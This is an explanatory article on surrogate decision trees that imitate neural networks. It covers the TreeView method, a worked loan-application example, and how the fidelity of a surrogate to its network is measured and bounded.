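# Explaining neural networks with trees built from partitions of their feature space, and what the fidelity of such trees means

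## What is a surrogate tree, and what is it meant to explain?

A surrogate tree is a decision tree that imitates a more complicated trained model, often a neural network, so that people can read the tree instead. Researchers call the complicated model a black box because its workings are too complex to follow directly, even for someone who knows the value of every parameter. The tree reaches its answer through a short series of yes-or-no tests.

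The idea is older than the current interest in explaining AI. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, date the first method for extracting rules from a network to 1988. They found that work on such methods surged in the 1990s, declined, and later revived, and that most of the methods they reviewed suit shallow networks better than deep ones. TreeView, which builds its tree from the activity inside a deep network, appeared during the revival, in 2016.

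Using a tree instead of a network is sometimes the right choice, but single trees rarely compete on complex prediction tasks, as Vidal and Ferry (2026) note in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*. With a surrogate, the network makes the predictions, and people read the tree to understand them. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, an early paper on such trees by Craven and Shavlik, gave two reasons for wanting one. Designers and users need to understand how a system reaches its decisions before they can be confident in it. A network may also have found a relationship in the data that nobody had noticed, which scientists can't use unless they can read it.

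### From input to activation to class

A neural network classifier takes in a list of numbers and returns one of a fixed set of classes. A bank might feed in a borrower's income and debt and get back "repay" or "default". The network computes its answer using layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function to produce its activation. The next layer does the same with those activations, and so on up to the output layer, which computes a score for each class. The network returns the class with the highest score. The layers between input and output are called "hidden" because their values are neither the data nor the answer.

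A popular choice for the fixed function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero:

$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + \dots + w_px_p + b)$$

Here the $x$ values are the inputs, the $w$ values the weights, and $b$ the constant. Suppose one ReLU neuron computes 0.1 × income − 0.5 × debt − 1, with both amounts in thousands. A borrower with an income of 60 and a debt of 1 gives a sum of 4.5, so the activation is 4.5. An income of 52 with a debt of 12 gives −1.8, so the activation is 0. The neuron therefore divides borrowers along a slanted line, with an activation that is zero on one side and rises on the other.

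A neuron's activation of 4.5 is hard to interpret because, unlike a feature such as income, it has no name or unit. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error between the network's predictions and the true labels, and nothing in that procedure ties a neuron to a concept that people have a word for. Thiagarajan, Kailkhura and colleagues (2016) add in *TreeView* that learned representations are distributed, so several neurons can capture the same aspect of the data. Inspecting one neuron shows only part of the representation, while listing them all gives hundreds of numbers for a single input, even in a small network.

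The activations form a hidden feature space with one axis for each hidden neuron, whereas the input space has one axis for each raw variable, such as income or debt. Thiagarajan and colleagues reserve the term "feature space" for the hidden one, but statisticians normally use it for the input space. Tibshirani (2013), in *Tree-based methods for classification and regression*, describes trees as dividing "the feature space" into rectangles, meaning the space of the raw predictors. Vidal and Ferry also use the term for inputs. The difference affects what a reader can learn from a tree. A loan officer can readily understand a region of the input space such as "income above 31", but for a region of the hidden feature space such as "activation of neuron 17 above 2.3", somebody still has to work out which borrowers fall into it.

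### A tree as a partition

A decision tree divides a space into regions that do not overlap and together fill it. Each internal node of the tree holds a test, usually on one variable, such as "income ≤ 31". The test cuts a region in two, later tests cut the pieces again, and each final piece, or leaf, carries one answer. If the leaves correspond to regions $R_1, \dots, R_m$ with answers $c_1, \dots, c_m$, the whole tree is the function

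$$g(x) = c_j \quad \text{whenever } x \in R_j .$$

A tree that tests one variable at a time divides the space into regions with sides parallel to the axes. It can follow the slanted line of the neuron above only as a staircase, and finer steps require more leaves. A test on a weighted sum of variables (an oblique split) would follow the line exactly, but it is harder for a person to read.

A learning algorithm chooses each test by looking for the cut that leaves both sides as uniform as possible. Ten invented borrowers are enough to show the calculation.

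| Borrower | Income | Debt | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 4 | default |
| 2 | 22 | 9 | default |
| 3 | 25 | 2 | default |
| 4 | 28 | 7 | default |
| 5 | 34 | 3 | repay |
| 6 | 39 | 8 | repay |
| 7 | 45 | 5 | repay |
| 8 | 52 | 12 | default |
| 9 | 60 | 1 | repay |
| 10 | 71 | 6 | repay |

A common measure of how mixed a group is, given in scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the manual page of a Python software library, is the Gini impurity. If a share $p_k$ of the group belongs to class $k$, then

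$$H = \sum_k p_k(1-p_k).$$

A group with only one class has impurity 0. Five of the ten borrowers are in each class, so their impurity is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, the maximum for two classes.

The cut "income ≤ 31" puts four borrowers on the low side, all labelled default, so the impurity there is 0. The other six, five labelled repay and one default, fall on the high side, where the impurity is 5/6 × 1/6 + 1/6 × 5/6 ≈ 0.278. The algorithm weights each side by its share of the borrowers, which gives 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.278 ≈ 0.167, a drop of 0.333 from the original 0.5. The best cut on debt, at 8.5, puts two borrowers labelled default on one side and five labelled repay and three labelled default on the other, for a weighted impurity of 0.375 and a drop of only 0.125. With ten distinct values for each variable, there are nine places to cut on income and nine on debt. Of these eighteen cuts,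 "income ≤ 31" gives the largest drop, so the algorithm makes it the first test.

The procedure then repeats on each side. The low-income side is already pure, so it isn't split again. On the high-income side, "debt ≤ 10" separates borrower 8 from the other five and brings the impurity to zero. The finished tree has three leaves, which predict default for low income, repayment for higher income with debt up to 10, and default for higher income with more debt.

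This procedure is greedy, meaning that it takes the best cut at each step and never revisits it. Finding the best tree overall is an NP-complete problem, according to the scikit-learn documentation, which in practice rules out an exhaustive search on all but small cases. Tibshirani warns that a small change in the data can produce a dramatically different sequence of splits, since an early cut constrains everything below it. A slightly different sample might have put another variable at the top, which is a reason for caution when interpreting a tree's first test.

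### Fitting the tree to the network's answers

Nothing in the arithmetic depended on where the labels came from. If they record what the ten borrowers did, the result is an ordinary decision tree that predicts repayment. If they record what a neural network predicted for those borrowers, the result is a surrogate tree for the network. The recipe is short:

1. Choose a set of inputs.
2. Run the black box $f$ on them and record its answers.
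3. Fit a tree $g$ to those answers.
4. Check how often $g$ and $f$ agree, and read $g$.

*ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for querying explanations, fits a surrogate tree in a few lines of code. The code trains a network, collects its predicted labels on the training inputs, and fits a tree of depth three to those labels instead of the original ones. The tree can also be fitted using new or even artificial inputs, because the network will label any input of the right shape.

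The limit on depth is there for the reader. A surrogate with thousands of leaves might match the network closely and be no easier to follow. The R software package iml stops at depth two by default for this reason, according to R Documentation's *TreeSurrogate*, which allows at most four leaves. Vidal and Ferry write the compromise as a single objective. With $f$ for the black box, the task is to choose, from a family $\mathcal{G}$ of readable models,

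$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; L(g,f) + \lambda R(g),$$

where $L$ measures how far $g$ departs from $f$, $R$ measures the size of $g$, and $\lambda$ sets how much agreement the user will give up for a smaller tree. No true labels appear in the formula.

Suppose the labels in the table are a network's predictions rather than actual outcomes, and that borrower 2 in fact repaid while borrower 7 defaulted. The three-leaf tree matches the network's predictions for all ten borrowers and the actual outcomes for eight. Because the tree is meant to explain the network, it should reproduce the network's two mistakes. A tree that corrected them would describe this network less accurately, however useful it might be to the bank.

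*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) measured how far the two aims can diverge on real data, using a linear surrogate rather than a tree for a network that predicts medical insurance costs. It scored agreement by $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average. The surrogate scored 0.92 against the network's outputs but only 0.67 against the actual costs. The network scored 0.87 against the actual costs, and a linear model fitted directly to them scored 0.78. The surrogate therefore predicted costs less accurately than a model of the same form that ignored the network. This is one dataset and one small network, and the size of the gap may be different for trees. The reason for the gap still applies to them, because a surrogate can miss only a small part of the network and still lose much of the network's advantage, as happened here.

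### Querying the network or opening it up

The recipe above uses only the network's outputs. It needs no access to weights or activations, so it applies equally well to a network, a large ensemble of trees or a commercial model behind an online interface. The literature on rule extraction calls such methods pedagogical. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) traces the approach to work by Craven and Shavlik in 1994 and the name to Andrews and colleagues in 1995. Craven and Shavlik later built TREPAN, a tree extractor that works this way.

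Other methods use the network's internals. The methods that El Mekkaoui and colleagues call decompositional extract rules for each hidden and output neuron separately, then chain them into rules from input to output. These methods generally assume that each activation takes one of a few discrete values, such as on or off, which is a strong simplification for a ReLU neuron, whose activation can be any non-negative number. The review also has a middle category, eclectic methods, which examine the neurons but state their rules directly between inputs and outputs. TreeView uses the internals too, grouping hidden neurons by their activations before fitting a tree.

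A query-only tree describes which outputs a network gives for which inputs. It contains no information about the hidden layers, so two networks with very different internals but identical outputs would get the same tree, given the same inputs and fitting procedure. A method that reads activations has data that could help explain the computation between input and output, but it depends on the network's architecture, and its results may need to be translated back into variables that people know.

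### Global and local surrogates

A global surrogate is meant to approximate the black box over the whole range of inputs, while a local one is meant to do so only near a single input, usually a case that somebody wants explained. To build a local surrogate, the analyst generates points around that case, labels them with the black box, and fits a simple model to the labelled points, optionally giving nearer points more weight.

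Borrower 8, with an income of 52 and a debt of 12, shows why a local surrogate is attractive. Among borrowers with incomes near 52, the answer depends only on the test "debt ≤ 10". The global tree needs another test, for people quite unlike borrower 8. *Context-Adaptive Inference* describes the opposite danger, that a global surrogate smooths away distinct regimes in the model's behaviour.

*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) proposes reporting where the local and global views disagree and flagging the regions where the global surrogate is unreliable.

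A weakness of local surrogates is that their explanations can change with the size of the neighbourhood, which the analyst must choose. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, trained a network on a toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons and chose one point to explain. They drew 2,000 random points from a circle around it, fitted a simple linear classifier to the network's predictions, and repeated this with smaller and smaller circles. The first variable's coefficient was positive in the largest circle, which suggested that raising the variable favoured one class, but negative in the smaller circles. An analyst who tried only one radius would not have seen this reversal.

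Every comparison of surrogates involves three quantities. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs agree with the black box's on a stated distribution of inputs. Coverage is the share of inputs, or the extent of the region, to which the explanation applies. Complexity is the size of the explanation, measured, for instance, by its number of leaves, its depth or the number of variables it uses.

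Improving one of them usually makes another worse. In a toy example by Poyiadzi and colleagues, a global tree with a depth of five and seven leaves agreed with the black box on 92% of a grid of points. They argue that on a smaller region, a tree of the same size could agree at least as often, or a smaller tree could agree as often. In the example of the ten borrowers, the tree with three leaves matches the network on all ten. Without the debt test, it has two leaves and matches on nine. A two-leaf tree can still match perfectly if it keeps only the debt test and applies only to incomes above 31, but then it covers only six of the ten borrowers.

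## How does TreeView turn hidden features into a tree?

Every test in the borrower examples was on income or debt, but a TreeView tree tests which group an input's hidden activations fall into. Thiagarajan and colleagues presented the method at a workshop in Barcelona in December 2016. They describe it for fully connected networks, where each neuron takes in every activation from the layer before, and think it could be extended to other architectures.

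TreeView treats the black box as two maps in sequence, $f = T_{YZ} \circ T_{XY}$. The first, $T_{XY}$, takes an input in the input space $\mathcal{X}$ to its activations in the hidden feature space $\mathcal{Y}$. The second, $T_{YZ}$, takes those activations to a class label in $\mathcal{Z}$. TreeView replaces the activations with a short list of labels.

### Two clusterings, a set of forests and a tree

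The labels come from clustering, which sorts items into groups whose members lie close together. A common algorithm, k-means, places a chosen number of centres, assigns each item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats until the groups stop changing. TreeView clusters twice, first the neurons and then the inputs:

1. Run the $T$ training inputs through the network and record the activations of hidden layer $\ell$ in a matrix $\mathbf{Y}_\ell$, with one row for each of the layer's $N_\ell$ neurons and one column for each input.
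2. Cluster the rows. This sorts the neurons into $K$ groups, called factors, $\mathbf{F}_1^\ell, \dots, \mathbf{F}_K^\ell$.
3. Within each factor, cluster the columns. This sorts the $T$ inputs into $L$ groups, using only that factor's neurons, and gives every input one cluster label per factor.
4. Stack the labels in a matrix $\mathbf{M}$ with $K$ rows and $T$ columns. The column for an input is its meta-feature.
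5. For each factor $i$, train a random forest $\mathcal{P}_i^\ell$ to predict an input's cluster label from its raw variables.
6. Fit a decision tree that predicts the class from the meta-feature.

A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote. Each tree trains on a different random sample of the data and considers only a random subset of the variables at each split (Kronziel, Wieder and colleagues, *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation*, 2026). The vote is usually more accurate than a single tree. TreeView uses the forests to link the hidden groups back to variables that people know. Thiagarajan and colleagues fit the surrogate tree to the meta-features, although *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) describes it as generated from the forest.

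Thiagarajan and colleagues group the neurons first to deal with the overlap between them, and expect each factor to represent one aspect of the data. The algorithm doesn't check this, and the clustering returns $K$ groups whether or not the neurons have $K$ distinct roles.

The description of step 2 is also ambiguous. TreeView groups neurons with a "similar distribution of activations across the whole training set", which could mean neurons that are active on the same inputs or neurons that are active equally often on different inputs. The example below assumes the first reading, because neurons that respond to different inputs hardly capture one aspect of the data. The paper also describes the factors as "potentially overlapping", which would let one neuron influence several labels, but ordinary clustering puts each neuron in exactly one group.

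$K$ labels that can each take $L$ values divide the hidden feature space into at most $L^K$ cells, one for each possible meta-feature. Two factors with two groups each give four cells, while ten factors with five groups each give 9,765,625, nearly all of which would be empty on a dataset of a few thousand inputs. Each leaf of the tree is a union of these cells. The partition therefore limits how well the tree can imitate the network. If the network assigns different classes to two inputs in the same cell, no tree built on the meta-features can reproduce both answers, however many leaves it has.

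### Eight loan applications

Consider an invented network that sorts loan applications into three classes: approve, review and refuse. It has one hidden layer of four ReLU neurons, which replace these sums with zero when they are negative (amounts in thousands):

- neuron 1: 0.1 × income − 3
- neuron 2: 0.1 × income − 2.5
- neuron 3: 0.3 × debt − 1.5
- neuron 4: 0.2 × debt − 0.8

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
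|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 23 | 29 | 26 | 48 | 62 | 55 | 70 |
| Debt | 3 | 5 | 2 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| Neuron 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Neuron 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Network's class | refuse | refuse | review | refuse | approve | approve | review | review |

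The four neuron rows form the matrix $\mathbf{Y}_\ell$, with $N_\ell = 4$ and $T = 8$. To find $K = 2$ factors, we treat each row as a point with eight coordinates and measure the straight-line distances between the points. Neurons 1 and 2 are about 1.1 apart, neurons 3 and 4 are 0.9 apart, and every other pair is at least 4.7 apart. Factor 1 therefore consists of neurons 1 and 2, and factor 2 of neurons 3 and 4.

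Next come the $L = 2$ groups of applications within each factor. On neurons 1 and 2, applications A to D have activations at or near zero, and E to H have much larger ones. On neurons 3 and 4, the applications with large activations are D, G and H. A clustering algorithm would number the groups arbitrarily, but "low" and "high" are easier to follow:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
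| Factor 1 | low | low | low | low | high | high | high | high |
| Factor 2 | low | low | low | high | low | low | high | high |

This is the meta-feature matrix $\mathbf{M}$. Each application now has two labels instead of four activations, and the eight applications occupy all four cells.

The tree comes from the same greedy procedure as before, with the network's classes as its target. The network refuses three applications, sends three to review and approves two, so the Gini impurity at the start is 0.656. A split on factor 1 lowers the weighted impurity to 0.438, and a split on factor 2 lowers it only to 0.567, so factor 1 comes first. On the high side, factor 2 then separates the approvals (E and F) from the reviews (G and H). On the low side, another split would create two leaves that both predict "refuse", so the tree can stop there. It has three leaves:

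- factor 1 low: refuse
- factor 1 high and factor 2 low: approve
- factor 1 high and factor 2 high: review

This tree matches the network on seven of the eight applications. The exception is C, which the network sends to review and the tree refuses. The activations of A and C differ only at neuron 2, where A has 0 and C has 0.4. The network must give them different answers because of that difference, which the clustering has erased. A deeper tree wouldn't help, because A, B and C share a cell.

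A new application has an income of 58 and a debt of 12. In the training data, every application with an income of 48 or more is labeled "high" for factor 1, so the first forest predicts "high" for that factor. Every application with a debt of 11 or more is labeled "high" for factor 2, so the second forest also predicts "high". The tree checks factor 1, then factor 2, and returns "review". The network also returns "review", from activations of 2.8, 3.3, 2.1 and 1.6, which are close to those of application G.

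When a factor has more than two groups, the coding of the labels matters. Suppose a factor has groups 1, 2 and 3, and the tree algorithm treats these labels as quantities. A test such as "label ≤ 1" can separate group 1 from the rest, but no single test of that form can separate group 2, and renumbering the groups could change the tree. Standard algorithms can avoid this problem. According to *ACT* (2025), CART can divide categories into any two sets, while C4.5 can give each category its own branch. Thiagarajan and colleagues do not name their tree algorithm or say how they code the labels.

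### Reading the display as a series of rejections

TreeView's display is a grid with a column for each class and a row for each factor that the tree consults. The reader goes down the rows and sees which classes drop out. For the application traced above, the grid would look like this:

| Factor consulted | Approve | Review | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 1: high | possible | possible | rejected |
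| Factor 2: high | rejected | remains | rejected |

In this small grid, a class counts as rejected once no training application of that class remains at the current tree node. Thiagarajan and colleagues instead consider a class rejected when the activations in a factor clearly discriminate between it and the true class, and they assume the example's true label is known. They give no threshold for "clearly".

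This assumption makes the display better suited to debugging than to explaining new predictions. A developer studying a network's failures on labelled test cases has the true labels, but a loan officer with a new application doesn't yet know whether the borrower will repay. The officer could use the network's predicted class instead, but the grid would then show rejections relative to a class that might be wrong.

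The factors, like the neurons, don't come with names, so the display lists the raw input variables beside each factor, ranked by their importance in that factor's forest. In the example, income would come first for factor 1 and debt for factor 2, so the reader could interpret the grid as "high income rules out refusal, and high debt then rules out approval".

A ranking that puts income first gives no threshold or direction, so a reader who doesn't also look at the data can't tell which incomes belong to which group. Kronziel and colleagues point out that importance scores also miss interactions between variables and the decision paths inside the forest.

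Correlated variables make the rankings even less reliable. One common score adds up how much each variable reduces impurity across all the trees. Another shuffles one variable's values and measures how much accuracy the forest loses. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) gives the example of an important variable with three close correlates. Shuffling it may reduce accuracy only slightly, because the forest can still use the other three, so the variable looks unimportant. In simulations averaged over 1,000 runs, *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) found that variables with no effect on the outcome got the highest impurity-based scores when some inputs were more strongly correlated than others.

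### The demonstration on image segments

TreeView's demonstration used *Image Segmentation* (1990), a public dataset from the UCI Machine Learning Repository. It contains 2,310 patches, each three pixels by three, drawn from seven outdoor photographs. Nineteen numerical attributes describe each patch's position, contrast and colour, and the task is to assign the patch to one of seven classes: brickface, sky, foliage, cement, window, path or grass. A copy of the dataset's notes at the University of Waterloo lists 30 training and 300 test patches for each class, so random guessing would be right about one time in seven.

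Overlap among the attributes seriously affects the input rankings here. One of the nineteen, the number of pixels in the patch, is always nine. Seven others depend only on the patch's average red, green and blue. They are the three averages, their mean (intensity), and three "excess" scores such as $2R - (G + B)$ for red, which is three times the difference between red and intensity. Three more are nonlinear transformations of the same colours. A forest can separate patches by redness using any of several attributes, so the credit for redness may be spread over all of them, and an attribute's rank depends partly on how many near-copies it has.

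Thiagarajan and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 128, 64 and 64 neurons. At each training step, they switched off a random tenth of the neurons in each hidden layer (a dropout rate of 0.1). They then used random forests to predict the meta-features and passed these to a decision tree. They report classification accuracies of "96% and 94% respectively", which probably means 96% for the network and 94% for the surrogate.

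The TreeView paper shows the display for two patches. For the patch that the network classified correctly, the first factor ruled out grass, path, sky and window at once. Ruling out cement took three more factors, which implies that $K$ was at least four. The other patch was a window that the network misclassified, and its factors did not clearly separate window from foliage. These two chosen cases illustrate how to read the grid but don't establish how often it is informative. No users tested the display either, so it remains an assumption that analysts can use the rankings to connect classes to inputs correctly.

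Repeating the demonstration would take much guesswork, because Thiagarajan and colleagues do not state $K$, $L$, the clustering method, the layer they clustered, the size of the tree or the number of trees in each forest. They also don't say whether they fitted the surrogate tree to the network's predictions or to the true labels, and only a tree fitted to the predictions is strictly a surrogate. Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), who also cluster activations, are more explicit. In *Cluster Paths*, they use k-means and choose the smallest number of clusters at which agreement with the network levels off.

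### Interpretability without loss of accuracy?

Thiagarajan and colleagues present TreeView as a way to make a model interpretable without compromising its accuracy. Any surrogate leaves the network's accuracy unchanged, because the network still makes the predictions. They also make the stronger claim that the surrogate itself does not trade accuracy for simplicity, citing the two accuracies as evidence.

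The fall in accuracy from 96% to 94% means that the surrogate makes 50% more errors than the network, six per hundred cases rather than four. How reliable this difference is depends on the number of test cases. Delve's *The Image-seg dataset* (1996), a page in a University of Toronto archive, lists the dataset's supplied split as 210 training and 2,100 test patches. On 2,100 patches, the surrogate would make 126 errors and the network 84, a clear difference. If the test set was a random tenth of the data, the difference would be about five patches, which could easily be chance. The demonstration includes no description of the split and no statement that the accuracies refer to held-out data.

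A baseline is also missing. Dietterich (1999) ran the tree algorithm C4.5 on the raw attributes of this dataset in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*. A single tree, with no network involved, was right on about 96.7% of cases, give or take 0.7 points. The comparison is rough because Dietterich used ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on nine tenths of the data each time, and a tree trained on only 210 patches would presumably do worse. The C4.5 tree may also have been too large to read comfortably. Still, if an ordinary tree can do about as well as the network, this dataset is a poor test of whether a surrogate resolves a conflict between accuracy and readability.

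The two accuracies also don't show how faithfully the surrogate imitates the network, which is what a reader of the display most needs to know. Thiagarajan and colleagues report no agreement rate, and models with accuracies of 96% and 94% could agree on anywhere from 90% to 98% of cases.

It is also unclear how much of TreeView should count as the explanation. The tree on the meta-features may be small, but it tests cluster labels, and $K$ random forests predict those labels from the raw input. Kronziel and colleagues note that forests are often considered black boxes, and their study looks for small sets of trees that could explain one. If each forest had 500 trees, as theirs did, the four factors implied by the demonstration would put 2,000 trees between the input and the tree that people read. Replacing each forest with one shallow tree would give readers thresholds on the raw variables,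 but would probably produce more wrong labels.

### Errors of the forests and errors of the tree

Because TreeView's surrogate works in two stages, it can depart from the network in two ways. Let $m(x)$ be the meta-feature that input $x$ gets from its actual activations, $\hat{m}(x)$ the meta-feature that the forests predict from its raw variables, and $\tau$ the decision tree. The full surrogate is $g(x) = \tau(\hat{m}(x))$. It can disagree with the network only if the forests have changed the meta-feature or the tree would have disagreed even with the correct one, so

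$$\Pr[\tau(\hat{m}(x)) \neq f(x)] \;\le\; \Pr[\tau(m(x)) \neq f(x)] + \Pr[\hat{m}(x) \neq m(x)].$$

The first term on the right is the error of the tree, including error from information lost in the clustering, and the second is the error of the forests. The second term can grow quickly with the number of factors. Ten forests that each get 99% of labels right could give a wrong meta-feature to as many as 10% of inputs, although a wrong label doesn't affect the tree's output if the tree never tests it.

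In the loan example, application C was purely a tree error, since its labels were correct but the tree still didn't match the network's answer. A forest error could occur for an application with an income of 43 and a debt of 12. Suppose the network refuses it. The activations of neurons 1 and 2 are 1.3 and 1.8, which are about 2.1 from the centre of the low group and 2.2 from the centre of the high group. The correct label for factor 1 is therefore "low", and with that label the tree would return "refuse", as the network does. But the first forest doesn't use the activations. The highest training income in the low group is 29 and the lowest in the high group is 48. Most of the forest's trees split near the middle of that gap, so the forest labels factor 1 "high" for an income of 43, and the tree returns "review".

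The two errors can also cancel. Suppose the income is the same, the debt is 11, and the network outputs "review". The correct labels would lead the tree to "refuse", but the forest makes the same mistake as before, so the surrogate also outputs "review". An agreement rate for the whole surrogate would count this as a success.

Someone who has the network can measure the two errors separately without much difficulty. Running new inputs through it and assigning their activations to the nearest cluster gives $m(x)$ directly. Feeding those labels to the tree isolates the tree's error, and comparing them with the forests' predictions isolates the forests' error. The 94% in the demonstration combines both errors. Zharov, Korzhenkov and colleagues (2018) measure the errors separately in *YASENN*, a related method that also compresses activations before describing the result in terms of the inputs.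 They check how well the compressed activations reproduce the network's output, advise against explaining inputs for which that error is high, and score the input-side description on its own.

The distinction affects how to interpret the display for the misclassified window. Thiagarajan and colleagues attribute the blurred display to the failure of the network's factors to separate window from foliage. That may be right, but the forests assign a patch's labels, so a network that separated the two classes well could produce a similar display if a forest put the patch in the wrong group, or if $L$ was too small to keep the classes apart. A developer who blamed the network might then retrain it when the fault was in one of the forests.

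## What does fidelity measure?

TreeView's accuracies of 96% and 94% leave open how often its tree and the network give the same answer. For models that return classes, this is the tree's fidelity:

$$F = \Pr_{x \sim \mu}\,[\,g(x) = f(x)\,]$$

Here $\mu$ is the evaluation distribution, from which the analyst draws inputs for the comparison. In practice, the analyst runs both models on a sample of these inputs and reports the fraction on which their outputs match. Fidelity doesn't depend on the true labels, so the inputs can be unlabelled.

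Some researchers use "fidelity" more broadly. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of ways to evaluate explanations, defines it as how well an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning. It sorts the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups. The group that matches the formula above is "output faithfulness", with 34 publications. Only three publications propose a measure of "internal faithfulness", for example whether the surrogate and the black box rely on the same input variables. Agreement between outputs is much easier to measure, but two models can produce the same outputs while relying on different variables.

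### Numbers and probabilities

Exact matches make little sense when a network predicts a quantity such as a medical bill. The usual measure is then the average squared difference between the two outputs, or $R^2$, which rescales it:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[(f(x)-g(x))^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

The denominator of $R^2$ is the squared error of a surrogate that always returns the network's average output. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), which uses $R^2$ for local surrogates, notes that a negative score means the surrogate does worse than that constant. In Eshbaugh's example of a score near zero, a network learned the curve $x \sin x$ almost perfectly from noisy data, but the linear surrogate scored −0.01 against the network because no straight line follows that curve.

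The denominator also makes $R^2$ sensitive to the choice of inputs. A mean squared error of 4 gives an $R^2$ of 0.96 on inputs where the network's outputs have a variance of 100, but only 0.6 on inputs where they have a variance of 10.

Most classifiers compute a probability for each class before they choose one, and class agreement ignores those probabilities. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, points out that probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same class. One way to keep the information is to average the squared difference in probability. Another is the squared Hellinger distance, which Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, use for a method that condenses many local surrogates into a few. For class probabilities $p_k$ from the network and $q_k$ from the surrogate, it is

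$$H^2(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(\sqrt{p_k}-\sqrt{q_k}\right)^2 .$$

The distance is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when the models put all their probability on different classes. Seppäläinen and colleagues call the average loss "fidelity", so in their results lower fidelity is better.

Two invented borrowers show how far the measures can diverge:

| Network's probability of "repay" | Surrogate's probability of "repay" | Same class? | Squared difference | Squared Hellinger distance |
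|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.99 | yes | 0.2304 | 0.2194 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | no | 0.0004 | 0.0002 |

If the bank only accepts or rejects applications, the surrogate's error matters only for the second borrower, who gets the wrong decision. If the bank sets interest rates from the probability, the error is large for the first borrower and small for the second.

### What two accuracies imply about agreement

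Suppose both models run on the same test set, where the network has accuracy $a$ and the surrogate has accuracy $b$. Each case has one correct class, so the models agree whenever both are right. The network is wrong on a share $1-a$ of cases and the surrogate on a share $1-b$. Even if these errors never overlap, both models are right on the remaining $a+b-1$. In the other direction, the models must disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, which happens on at least a share $|a-b|$ of cases. Therefore

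$$a + b - 1 \;\le\; F \;\le\; 1 - |a-b| .$$

For TreeView, this gives a range of 90% to 98%. In a hundred patches, the network makes four errors and the surrogate six. If the surrogate repeats all four of the network's errors, with the same wrong classes, the models disagree only on the surrogate's other two errors. If the errors fall on ten different patches, the models disagree on all ten. Because there are seven classes, the surrogate could also be wrong on the same four patches but choose a different wrong class from the network's each time. The models would then disagree on six patches, for a fidelity of 94%.

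Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) derived the same two limits in *Beyond accuracy* for a slightly different quantity, the share of cases on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026), which compares language models before and after compression, instead bounds the share on which both models are right. For accuracies of 96% and 94%, that share lies between 90% and 94%.

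The bottom of TreeView's range is about what chance would produce. If the two models' errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.96 × 0.94 of cases and both wrong on 0.04 × 0.06, a total of 90.5%. Geirhos and colleagues correct for this with Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

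For TreeView's two accuracies, kappa calculated on whether each model is right or wrong could be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.79. It can't reach 1 because the accuracies differ, a limit that *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) discusses in detail. Thiagarajan and colleagues had both models' answers, so they could have measured the agreement by counting the matches.

### The ceiling that a partition sets

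A tree can't reproduce differences in the network's answers within one cell of its partition, as application C showed. An analyst can calculate the resulting limit on fidelity before fitting a tree. Let $\pi_j$ be the share of inputs in cell $j$, and let $p_{jk}$ be the share of those inputs that the network assigns to class $k$. If the surrogate answers $k$ throughout the cell, it agrees with the network on a share $p_{jk}$ of the cell. The best it can do is to give the network's most common answer there, so the highest possible fidelity is

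$$F_{\max} = \sum_j \pi_j \, \max_k \, p_{jk} .$$

The eight loan applications in the TreeView example occupied four cells. Applications A, B and C shared one cell, where the network refused two and sent one to review. Within each of the other cells, every application got the same answer from the network. The ceiling on fidelity is therefore 3/8 × 2/3 + 1/8 + 2/8 + 2/8 = 7/8. The three-leaf tree reached this ceiling, since it matched the network on seven of the eight applications.

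A developer can use the ceiling to find out what to change. If the ceiling is 91% and the tree scores 90%, a deeper tree will hardly help, and the clustering needs more factors or more groups. If the ceiling is 99% and the tree scores 90%, the partition is detailed enough, and the tree is too small or badly fitted. Splitting a cell never lowers the ceiling, because each piece can keep the original cell's answer.

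A very fine partition, however, can have a high ceiling merely because many of its occupied cells contain a single training input, as may happen with ten factors of five groups each. The network's most common answer in such a cell is its answer to that one input, which counts as perfect agreement. To avoid this, the developer can find each cell's most common answer on one sample of inputs and count the matches on another.

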